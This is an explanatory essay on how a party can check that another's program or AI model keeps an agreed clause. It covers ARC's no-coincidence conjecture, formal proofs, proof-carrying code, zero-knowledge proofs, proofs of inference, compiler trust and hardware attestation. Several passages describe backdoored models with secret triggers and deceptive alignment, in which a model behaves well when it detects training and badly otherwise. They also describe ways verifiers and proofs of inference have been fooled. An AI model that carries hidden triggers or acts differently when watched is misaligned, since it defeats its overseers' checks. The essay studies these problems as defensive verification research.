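The advice serves as an explanation. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few theorists believe. The weaker requirement lets V accept plausible arguments that fall short of proof. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under one further assumption.

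The conjecture applies only to coincidences too unlikely to be due to chance. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that ten bits can specify any one of about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of holding, about ten will hold by chance alone.

### What it would mean for an inspector

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has an explanation that V accepts, so V would be complete in the sense that matters to honest developers, but it would not be sound. Neyman describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. Such a circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the ones that have P, and since no visible structure distinguishes them from the ones that don't, it will presumably accept those too. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are rare among random ones, but an adversary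 could submit one deliberately.

An earlier version of the conjecture used the property "outputs 1 on every input", which is nearly A's clause. Neyman dropped that version, partly because a verifier could meet the requirement by running the circuit on a few random inputs. That verifier would also accept a program with a single trigger, so a verifier good enough for the conjecture may be useless against a hostile author. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the advice in a reasonable time.

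If the conjecture is false, some circuits have astonishing properties for no reason that anyone could check quickly, and an inspector that relies on explanations would have to reject them. Neyman writes that this might cause ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change direction. The conjecture's failure would matter less to developers who build a reason for compliance into their program from the start.

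### Progress in 2026

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center has moved on to a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle, which it introduced in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The idea is that for any type of program, some method of estimating average behaviour from the code should do at least as well, on random programs of that type, as running those programs on random inputs.

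*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way than sampling to estimate the average output of simple feed-forward networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and works out an approximate distribution for the units in each layer in turn, without running the network. It describes each distribution by its mean, its variance and further numbers that measure how far it departs from a bell curve. For a network n units wide with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² once ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, where it sometimes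 beat sampling by a factor of more than 100.

The method's advantage grows as the event becomes rarer, which is where testing is weakest, and it can estimate a failure rate without observing any failures. But random weights contain no hidden behaviour, and a backdoor is the kind of structure that would make the estimate wrong unless someone supplied advice that pointed it out.

Progress is much slower for networks with structure. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks trained on simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that the team believes it more or less fully understands has 32. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate.

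In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that everything a network computes has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is feasible, and about 10% to ARC's most ambitious goals. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more doubtful. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that an explanation of limited size must leave things out, and he sees no reason why a search for good explanations would find one that covers a model's hidden scheming. In a 2026 reply, ARC drops the idea of choosing what to explain and proposes a single explanation of all the network's structure, with about as many parameters as the network itself. That might answer Matolcsi's objection, but the method would have to scale from 32 parameters to a trillion.

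### Networks that nobody meant to hide

The impossibility theorem for circuits concerns a program that someone deliberately obfuscated, using a secret key and a tool designed to make programs unreadable. Training can also produce a network that is very hard to read, because nothing in the process rewards clarity. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO-based circuit, though they find obfuscation in a looser sense much more plausible. No theorem here shows that checking a network made hard to read by training is infeasible, but the small networks in *AlgZoo* show that it can be very difficult.

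Unwanted behaviour can also arise by accident, like the rare errors that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found in their addition networks. A more worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it sees signs that it is in training and badly when those signs are missing. Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as an analogy for this, but the trigger in deceptive alignment isn't random. The defence that relearns the function may therefore fail, because the same kind of learning produced the deception and could produce it again. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the network that recognises training.

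If a network is illegible by accident, its developers can also help an inspector by showing how they made it. In the circuit proof, the defender could easily spot the trigger if it had the original secret key, and the data and intermediate versions from a training run might help in a similar way. Adversarially obfuscated weights could defeat any analysis of the finished network, so ARC plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. B's developers could keep such a record and share it with A, but a supplier who had hidden something on purpose would have a strong reason to withhold or forge it.

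## Programs written so that others can check them

B's developers have an advantage over any inspector, because they decide what kind of program B is. They can write code whose behaviour they can prove, then send A the proof along with the code.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. One such rule allows Q to follow from P and "P implies Q". A checker confirms each step in one pass through the list, so its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof can take much longer. A 1,000-bit proof is one of 2^1000 possible strings, and no known method always finds such a proof in a reasonable time when one exists.

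Some compliant programs cannot be proven compliant, for the reasons behind Rice's theorem. But people who write a program usually have some reason to think it works, and a proof can follow that reasoning.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let a computer safely run code from a stranger. They were working on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of the machine. Applications sometimes need to add code to the kernel, such as a filter that picks out certain network messages, and a faulty or malicious filter could read another user's data. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

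1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what added code may do.
2. The developer writes and compiles a program and proves that it obeys the policy, a step that Necula and Lee call certification.
3. The developer sends the program and the proof together.
4. The kernel reads the program and works out a logical formula that is true only if every instruction obeys the policy.
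5. A checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks. If not, the kernel rejects it.

Because the formula comes from the program itself, a developer can't attach a proof about some other program. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check will normally fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. The kernel therefore needs no cryptography or trusted third party.

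The patent on the method, *Safe to execute verification of software*, describes the checking program as "relatively simple and easy to trust". That is truer of step 5 than of step 4, which works out the formula. Andrew Appel noted in 2001 that the code for step 4 had about 23,000 lines of C in one commercial version, and a mistake in any of them could let a bad program through. He proposed starting from a definition of what each machine instruction does and leaving the developer to prove everything else.

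### A ten-line example

Suppose B keeps all its delay figures in one list, with its own figures first and A's after them. A third party asks for B's longest delay, and B answers with this program:

```
def longest_delay(records, own):
    # given: own >= 0, and the first own entries are B's
    longest = 0
    i = 0
    # invariant: 0 <= i <= own
    while i < own:
        if records[i] > longest:
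            longest = records[i]
        i = i + 1
    return longest
```

The policy allows the program to read `records[k]` only if 0 ≤ k < own. The lower limit matters because in Python `records[-1]` is the last entry, which would be one of A's figures.

The list could have any length, so the checker can't go through the cases one by one. Instead it uses the loop invariant on line 5, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The proof has three parts:

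1. The invariant holds at the start, because i is 0 and `own` is at least 0.
2. Each pass keeps it true. The program enters the loop only if i < own, so after adding 1, i is still at most `own`.
3. Every read obeys the policy, because inside the loop 0 ≤ i and i < own.

Each part takes a line or two of arithmetic, and together they cover every possible list. Since the program never reads A's figures, its answer can't depend on them. The program also halts, because own − i falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

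If line 6 said `i <= own`, the program would read one of A's figures on its last pass. The third part would then have to derive i < own from i ≤ own, but i < own is false when the two are equal. The developers could not get a proof by choosing a different invariant, because a sound proof system cannot prove that an unsafe program is safe.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, so it helps greatly when the loop's author supplies one. The proof also depends on the condition in line 2. If another part of B calls this function with a value of `own` that is too large, the function will read A's figures, so B's developers have to prove that every call meets that condition.

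### Languages that accept only checkable programs

Some programming languages automate much of this work with a type system. The compiler gives each piece of data a type and rejects code that breaks the rules for combining types. For A's clause, the types could be "private" and "public". A's figures and anything the program computes from them would be private, and the program could send only public data to third parties.

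The compiler also has to check for indirect leaks. The line `if figure > 10: send("late")` sends a fixed word, but whoever receives it learns that the figure is above 10. The language therefore has to forbid sending anything to a third party inside a branch that depends on private data. Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine proved in 1996 that a type system of this kind is sound for a simple language. Such a type system still rejects some harmless code, such as `send(figure - figure)`, which always sends zero.

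Other languages accept only programs that halt. In Rocq, formerly called Coq, a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, such as the rest of a list after the first item. The input eventually runs out, so the function must halt. Rocq rejects the usual version of quicksort, a standard sorting method, because it calls itself on newly built lists, and Rocq's automatic check can't establish that these are shorter than the original. The programmer has to add a proof that they are shorter.

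Such a language can't express every program that halts. In particular, it can't express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language. With an interpreter, someone could write a program that reads a program's text, runs that program on that same text, and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, it would have to output a number one greater than its own output, which is impossible. B probably doesn't need such an interpreter.

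Linux applies a similar restriction on a huge number of computers. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the machine, and a verifier inspects each program first. The verifier follows the possible paths through the code and tracks the range of values each number could have. It rejects the program if a read might fall outside the permitted memory, or if the inspection has covered a million instructions without finishing. Until 2019 it rejected every program that contained a loop.

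The verifier rejects many correct programs. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and a program sets y to 10 − x and reads position x + y of an eleven-item table. The sum is always 10, which is a valid position, but the verifier tracks x and y separately, so it calculates that the sum could be as high as 20 and rejects the program. Programmers often have to rewrite correct code until the verifier accepts it.

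The eBPF verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. In 2020 Manfred Paul used a mistake in how it calculated ranges for 32-bit numbers to take full control of a Linux machine at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. In 2023 Google researchers found another mistake, in a shortcut that lets the verifier skip paths it treats as already covered. Many Linux distributions now stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs.

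One reason for these bugs is that eBPF programs come without a proof of safety, so the verifier has to construct its own argument that each one is safe. That takes some 20,000 lines of C. The kernel that checks proofs in the language Lean has only a few thousand lines. People have also written independent versions of it, and A could run several on the same proof.

### The cost of a proof

Until recently, a full proof took more work than most projects could put in. The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including work on the tools, or around half a working day per line of code. Testing had found 16 defects, and the proof work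 found another 144.

Extending the proof to new hardware has also been slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, finished proving functional correctness for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design, in 2024, and announced in August 2026 that it had finished the security proofs. The final part proves confidentiality, meaning that a program running on seL4 can't learn information without authorisation. That is close to what A wants from B, but the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing and assumes that the hardware works correctly.

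AI has made proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, gives more detail. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs, and turned them into formal statements. Claude then proved that the code makes no memory errors on any input of up to 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not have established this. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed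 hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Less than three weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about libsignal, the reference code for the Signal messaging protocol. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. A reader has to trust only the roughly 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the behaviour of the processor's instructions, because Lean checks the rest. The proofs are about machine code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program built around libsignal's one-to-one messaging, rather than the whole library.

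Mathematics gives a better idea of how large a proof AI can now write:

| Proof | Lines | Who wrote it | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 200,000 | People | About 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 13 million | Dozens of AI agents and a researcher | 11 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, November 2026 | About 1.9 million | 1,000 AI agents | 28.7 hours |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | 43.1 million | Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff | 24 days |

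Claude's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), included proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the second attempt had no researcher steering it and used a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model writes. The agents in the second attempt started with some help, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first attempt.

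About 100 mathematicians originally took some 15,000 pages to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy places where the computer-checked proof had to depart from the published one, which human reviewers had accepted for decades. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026), by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel has now checked every logical step of the formalized proof.

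In the shipping deal, B's developers could therefore have AI agents write the proof, and A wouldn't have to trust the agents. B could even write the proof itself. A's computer would still need time to check millions of lines of proof, but A's staff would need to read only the statement being proved and the definitions it uses.

### When the specification misses something

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so a careless specification can make the proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is shifting to writing specifications and choosing what to model. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, but their point is sound. They discuss a developer who had Claude translate software into Lean and fixed 16 problems as a result. This was an effective way to find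 bugs, but it didn't show that the software was correct, because a proof about a translation applies to the original only if the translation is accurate.

The proofs about the 123 libraries avoid that problem by using the compiled code. But "makes no memory errors" means much the same for every program, while other requirements are specific to one program and often unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software that breaks such unwritten rules. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a program might let a customer cancel someone else's order without misusing memory.

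A and B can reduce this risk by choosing a clause that is stricter than they need but easier to define. "Never reveals A's figures" is hard to state exactly, while "never reads A's figures when answering a third party" took one line in the example above. The stricter clause also prevents B from giving answers that would use the figures harmlessly.

### Learned components and Legg's theorem

A trained neural network is harder to check, because its developers may not know why it works. It also often does a job that nobody can define exactly, such as recognising a paraphrase. Proofs that are easy to produce don't help much when the developers have neither a specification nor an argument to formalise.

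In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg identified a limit that would remain even with unlimited computing power. He studied programs that read the start of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Let Pₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

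A predictor in Pₙ can't have complexity much below n bits. For any predictor p, a program can generate a sequence that p never learns by running p and always outputting the opposite digit. That program is only slightly longer than the shortest description of p. If p is in Pₙ, it learns every sequence of complexity n or less, so this sequence must have complexity above n, and p's shortest description can't be much shorter than n bits. Legg shows that Pₙ does contain predictors, including some not much longer than n bits.

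If a formal system that proves only true statements contained a proof that some predictor is in Pₙ, a program could go through all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first such proof, and output the predictor. Apart from the rules of the system, the program needs only the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large enough n, the program would be a shorter description of the predictor than any that can exist. This is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text.

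Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. But the theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that take an extremely long time to compute. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large n. That predictor is far too slow to use, but nothing prevents a proof of what it can learn.

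The theorem is also about proving that a predictor is powerful, but A only needs to know that the program complies. A program that filters B's predictions so that it never outputs D can have a very short proof of compliance, even if nobody can prove how good the predictions are.

### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of proofs. Developers would need a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would produce a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The certificate might only put a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof above some level of risk or capability, since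 critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic objects on similar grounds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that one type of proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

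In a reply to Dickson's post, a supporter of provable safety argues that the need for formal methods and the tools for them are both changing quickly. The supporter also argues that developers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever they have built. Chip designers already do some of this. By splitting up the problem, one group cut the computing time for a proof that a circuit divides correctly to 7.5 hours. But designers still rely on simulation to check large, complex systems.

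The proofs of 2026 have largely answered the complaint that verification costs too much, but not Dickson's main objection, because they are all about programs or mathematics, where people can define the rules exactly. No one has produced a comparable proof about an epidemic or a human reader. Dickson's objection is therefore much weaker against a clause about which data leaves B's computer than against a promise that B will never damage A's business.

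### A learned part inside a verified shell

B's developers can combine a neural network they can't verify with a small program they can verify. Suppose B uses one language model to plan routes with A's figures and another to answer third parties. The developers run the two models in separate compartments on the seL4 kernel. A small program, the shell, gives the planning model no connection to third parties and the answering model no access to A's figures or the plans. The proof has to cover the shell and the kernel, but not the models' billions of parameters, because the separation holds whatever the models compute.

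This separation makes B less useful, because the answering model can't tell a customer when a ship will arrive if the arrival time depends on a plan that used A's figures. A might agree to an exception that lets the planning model pick one of 16 fixed messages for the shell to pass on. Each message can then reveal at most four bits, however capable the model is, if the shell also fixes when messages go out. Ten messages a day could leak up to 40 bits, which may be enough for a few figures. A third party could also learn something by watching where B's ships go, and no proof about the software would prevent that.

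Engineers use similar designs for machines that move. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-understood one takes over if the machine gets close to an unsafe state. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still bring the machine back to safety, so the designers need a good model of how the machine moves. B's shell is easier to make safe because it can always block a message. However, it protects A's figures only if B's computer is running the shell that A checked.

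## Proving facts about secret code and about the code that runs

B's developers may not want to show A that shell, or any other part of B, because the code could contain trade secrets or mistakes that a reader could exploit. But if they show A nothing, A has only their word that B keeps the clause.

AI companies have the same problem with their customers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) points out that companies keep their models' weights secret because the weights are valuable, so customers can't tell which model produced an answer. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar choice for a security analyst who finds a flaw in important software. Publishing the flaw could harm the software's users, but telling only the vendor lets the vendor ignore it.

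### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to a program, B's developers add a long random number to its text and compute the result's hash, which is a fixed-length digest of perhaps 256 bits. They give A only the hash. Finding a second program and number with the same hash is infeasible, so the developers can't switch programs later. A can't test guesses about the program, because A doesn't know the random number.

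A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the school with three exam slots has found a clash-free timetable and wants to prove this to an inspector without showing it:

1. The school shuffles the three slots at random and commits to each exam's slot separately.
2. The inspector picks two exams that share a student.
3. The school opens those two commitments by revealing the slots and the random numbers.
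4. The inspector checks that the slots are different.

If no timetable works, at least one pair of exams fails the check. With 1,000 pairs to choose from, the inspector has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a cheating school each round. After 20,000 rounds, each with a new shuffle, the school's chance of escaping is at most about one in 500 million. The inspector learns nothing about the timetable, because in each round the inspector sees only two different slots in random order, which the inspector could have made up alone.

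Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published this protocol in 1986. The timetable problem is NP-complete, so the protocol gives a zero-knowledge proof for every NP problem, provided that secure commitments exist. Practical systems are far more efficient, and many avoid the back-and-forth by taking the inspector's choices from a hash of the commitments, so the proof is a single file that anyone can check.

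### A hidden program that keeps a clause

"This program never outputs D" may have no short certificate. But "I hold a proof, at most a million lines long, that this program never outputs D" has one, which is the proof itself. B's developers can therefore publish a commitment c and prove this statement in zero knowledge:

*I know a program P, a random number r and a proof π such that hash(P, r) = c, and π proves that P keeps the clause.*

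A learns that the program behind c complies, without seeing P or π.

*Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais and colleagues, 2021) does this with static analysis, which establishes facts about a program without running it. One of its examples is taint analysis, which checks whether sensitive data, or anything the program computes from it, can reach a forbidden place. This check is close to A's clause, and it does much the same job as a type system with private and public data.

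Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, which produces short zero-knowledge proofs that someone holds a valid Lean proof of a public statement. It handled 57.9% of the theorems in one of Lean's core libraries and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library within 4.5 minutes per theorem.

zkPi leaves out some features of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, avoided this by running an existing Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly.

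| Hidden fact | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow analysis of a 2,000-line program (Fang and colleagues) | 29 minutes | 128 bytes | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Taint analysis of a 12,800-line program (Fang and colleagues) | 7 minutes | 282 kilobytes | 66 seconds |
| Lean proof that n + m = m + n (Wang and colleagues) | 16 minutes | 4 kilobytes | 0.28 seconds |

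Lean checks the last of these proofs in 2.6 milliseconds without cryptography. Most of the 16 minutes is fixed overhead, but the part that grows with the proof still took about 46,000 times as long as the ordinary check. At that ratio, a proof that Lean can check in an hour would take about five years with the cryptography. B's developers could use these methods for a small shell, but not yet for the multi-million-line proofs that AI agents now write.

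### A secret quantum circuit

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a result that it didn't want to publish in full. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits with which a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies. One circuit needs at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits. Publishing the circuits would have helped thieves, but Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that publishing estimates without evidence could itself damage public confidence in the currencies.

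They proved instead that they had a circuit of the stated size that passed 9,024 tests, with the test inputs taken from a hash of the circuit. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 1 in 2^131 chance of passing that many random tests, but one that fails on 0.1% has about a 1 in 8,300 chance. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, notes that adding operations that do nothing changes the hash, and with it the test inputs. A designer could try thousands of such variations of a faulty circuit until one passes.

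This evidence was good enough for Google's purpose, since a circuit that usually works is still dangerous. It would be no use to A, because B could pass every test and still defect on one secret message.

The program that ran the tests also had bugs. Wang and colleagues recount that the security company Trail of Bits exploited these bugs to make a valid proof that it had an even better circuit, though it had no such circuit. Google fixed the problem in April. Getting the checking program right matters more with zero-knowledge proofs, because nobody outside can look at the hidden data and notice that something is wrong.

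A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop others from discovering the secret independently either. Craig Gidney, who worked on the circuits, writes that the team didn't expect the proofs "to survive the year". The circuits use the same basic parts as many others, so published improvements to those parts gradually reveal the secret.

### Obfuscated programs with a willing author

If iO exists, no efficient inspector can be sound and also accept honest programs that someone has padded and obfuscated. But that inspector has only the obfuscated code. B's developers also have the original program P, a proof π that it keeps the clause, and the random numbers r that the obfuscator used. If Q is the obfuscated program, they can prove in zero knowledge:

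*I know P, r and π such that obfuscating P with r gives exactly Q, and π proves that P keeps the clause.*

Anyone who had P, r and π could check this by running the obfuscator and a proof checker, so it is an NP statement. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues note in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* that every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. Since the obfuscator preserves behaviour, Q satisfies the clause too.

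Nobody can prove this about the sabotaged program, which replies D to a secret message s. Obfuscating a compliant program always gives a compliant program, so no compliant P could have produced it. A can now tell the compliant program from the sabotaged one, although it still can't learn anything from Q's code. If the developers lose P, r and π, they may be no better at checking Q than anyone else.

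The argument requires the obfuscator to preserve behaviour, but not to hide anything. It would work with a commercial obfuscator if someone had proved that the obfuscator never changes what a program does. Obfuscation is only necessary if A will run the code itself. If B runs on its owner's computers, A needs only the commitment.

### Proofs of inference

Nobody can yet prove much about what B's language models will always do, but A may still want to know that a particular answer came from the model the two sides agreed on. A proof of inference shows that the committed model gives output y on input x.

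Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. Many provers use the sumcheck protocol to prove such sums without making the verifier add them up. For a tiny example, take f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the prover claims a total of 11:

1. The prover sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 5x + 3.
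2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The prover now has to show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) equals g(10), which is 53.
4. The same steps deal with y, and the verifier then needs the value of f at only one random point.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false g, such as 6x + 3. That line meets the true one only at x = 0, so at x = 10 the prover would have to defend 63 instead of 53. The real protocol picks its random numbers from an enormous range, so a false claim almost never becomes true by luck. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the prover looks up their values in a table fixed in advance.

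Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the speeds of existing systems, including zkLLM, DeepProve and a commercial prover from the company Attestable:

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-type | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 174 tokens a minute | Ordinary server |
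| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | Ordinary server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

In their own tests, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. Checking a proof is much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier needs 1 to 3.7 seconds for a whole answer. Attestable's figures are by far the best, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company didn't say which proof system it used when it announced them in August 2026, so A couldn't have judged how hard its proofs are to forge.

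*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the prover commits to every number in the computation and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But each check reveals some of the weights and could miss a small change elsewhere in the network.

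Even a full proof can establish less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues found that the public version of zkLLM they tested still accepted a proof after they changed the model's weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. They also describe an attack in which a company gives a valid proof that it ran the large model customers paid for, but has picked weights that make that model do no more than a small one.

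### One answer and every answer

A proof of inference shows that the model produced a particular answer, whether that answer is C or D. If B's model has a hidden trigger, B's owner can still give a valid proof of every inference, including the one in which the model defects.

Some systems prove more general facts about a hidden model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model does on inputs that an auditor chooses, which takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input. This keeps the weights secret, but like other testing, it can miss a rare trigger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a model and its training data, proves that the training produced the model, and later answers auditors' questions. A could use such a system to ask whether its figures were in the training data.

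A different approach is to train a model to prove each answer correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof can be the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. A simple verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

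For every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, which is small, whatever model it is checking. The model's own accuracy is guaranteed only on average. If the verifier accepts its answers on a fraction β of typical inputs, the model is right on at least a fraction β − s of typical inputs, but it may fail on any particular one.

B's shell could turn guarantees about single answers into a general rule by blocking every message without a valid proof. A bad model would then make B less useful, but its wrong answers wouldn't get out. The proof would have to be about something A cares about. For example, a proof of inference could show that the answering model received only the customer's request and B's own records. The shell has to block unproven messages itself, because a third party that receives A's figures has no reason to complain about a missing proof.

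### From source code to machine code

All of these proofs are about a particular program, and B's computer might run a different one. The difference can arise even if B's developers are honest. They write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a compiler could betray them:

1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
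2. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result.
3. The attacker restores the original source.

From then on, the installed compiler turns clean compiler source into a corrupted compiler, and each new compiler does the same. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler does not reveal the corruption.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. Suppose K is the installed compiler and S is its source, so compiling S with K should give K again. The tester compiles S with an unrelated compiler, which gives a program X. X's machine code differs from K's, but X should do the same job. The tester then compiles S with X, and the result should match K bit for bit. If K contains Thompson's attack and the unrelated compiler doesn't, the result won't match K. Wheeler applied the test to the widely used GCC compiler in his 2009 dissertation. A match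 shows that K corresponds to S, but someone still has to check that S is harmless.

The comparison works only if a compiler always gives the same output for the same source. Many builds vary because they record the date, the folder name or the order in which the computer listed the files. Developers who use reproducible builds remove these differences, so anyone with the source can rebuild a program and compare it with the published version. If B's source is secret, its developers could run the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine and prove that the committed source gives the published machine code. They could also prove directly that the machine code satisfies the clause, the approach that Google DeepMind took with libsignal.

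### Hardware attestation

A still has to find out which machine code B's computer has loaded. Hardware attestation uses a chip with a protected area for running code and a secret key that its manufacturer installed:

1. The chip computes a hash of the code as it loads it into the protected area.
2. A sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the hash together with that number.
4. A uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, then compares the hash with that of the program it approved.

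The random number stops B's owner from replaying an old answer. Unlike a proof of inference, attestation barely slows the program down.

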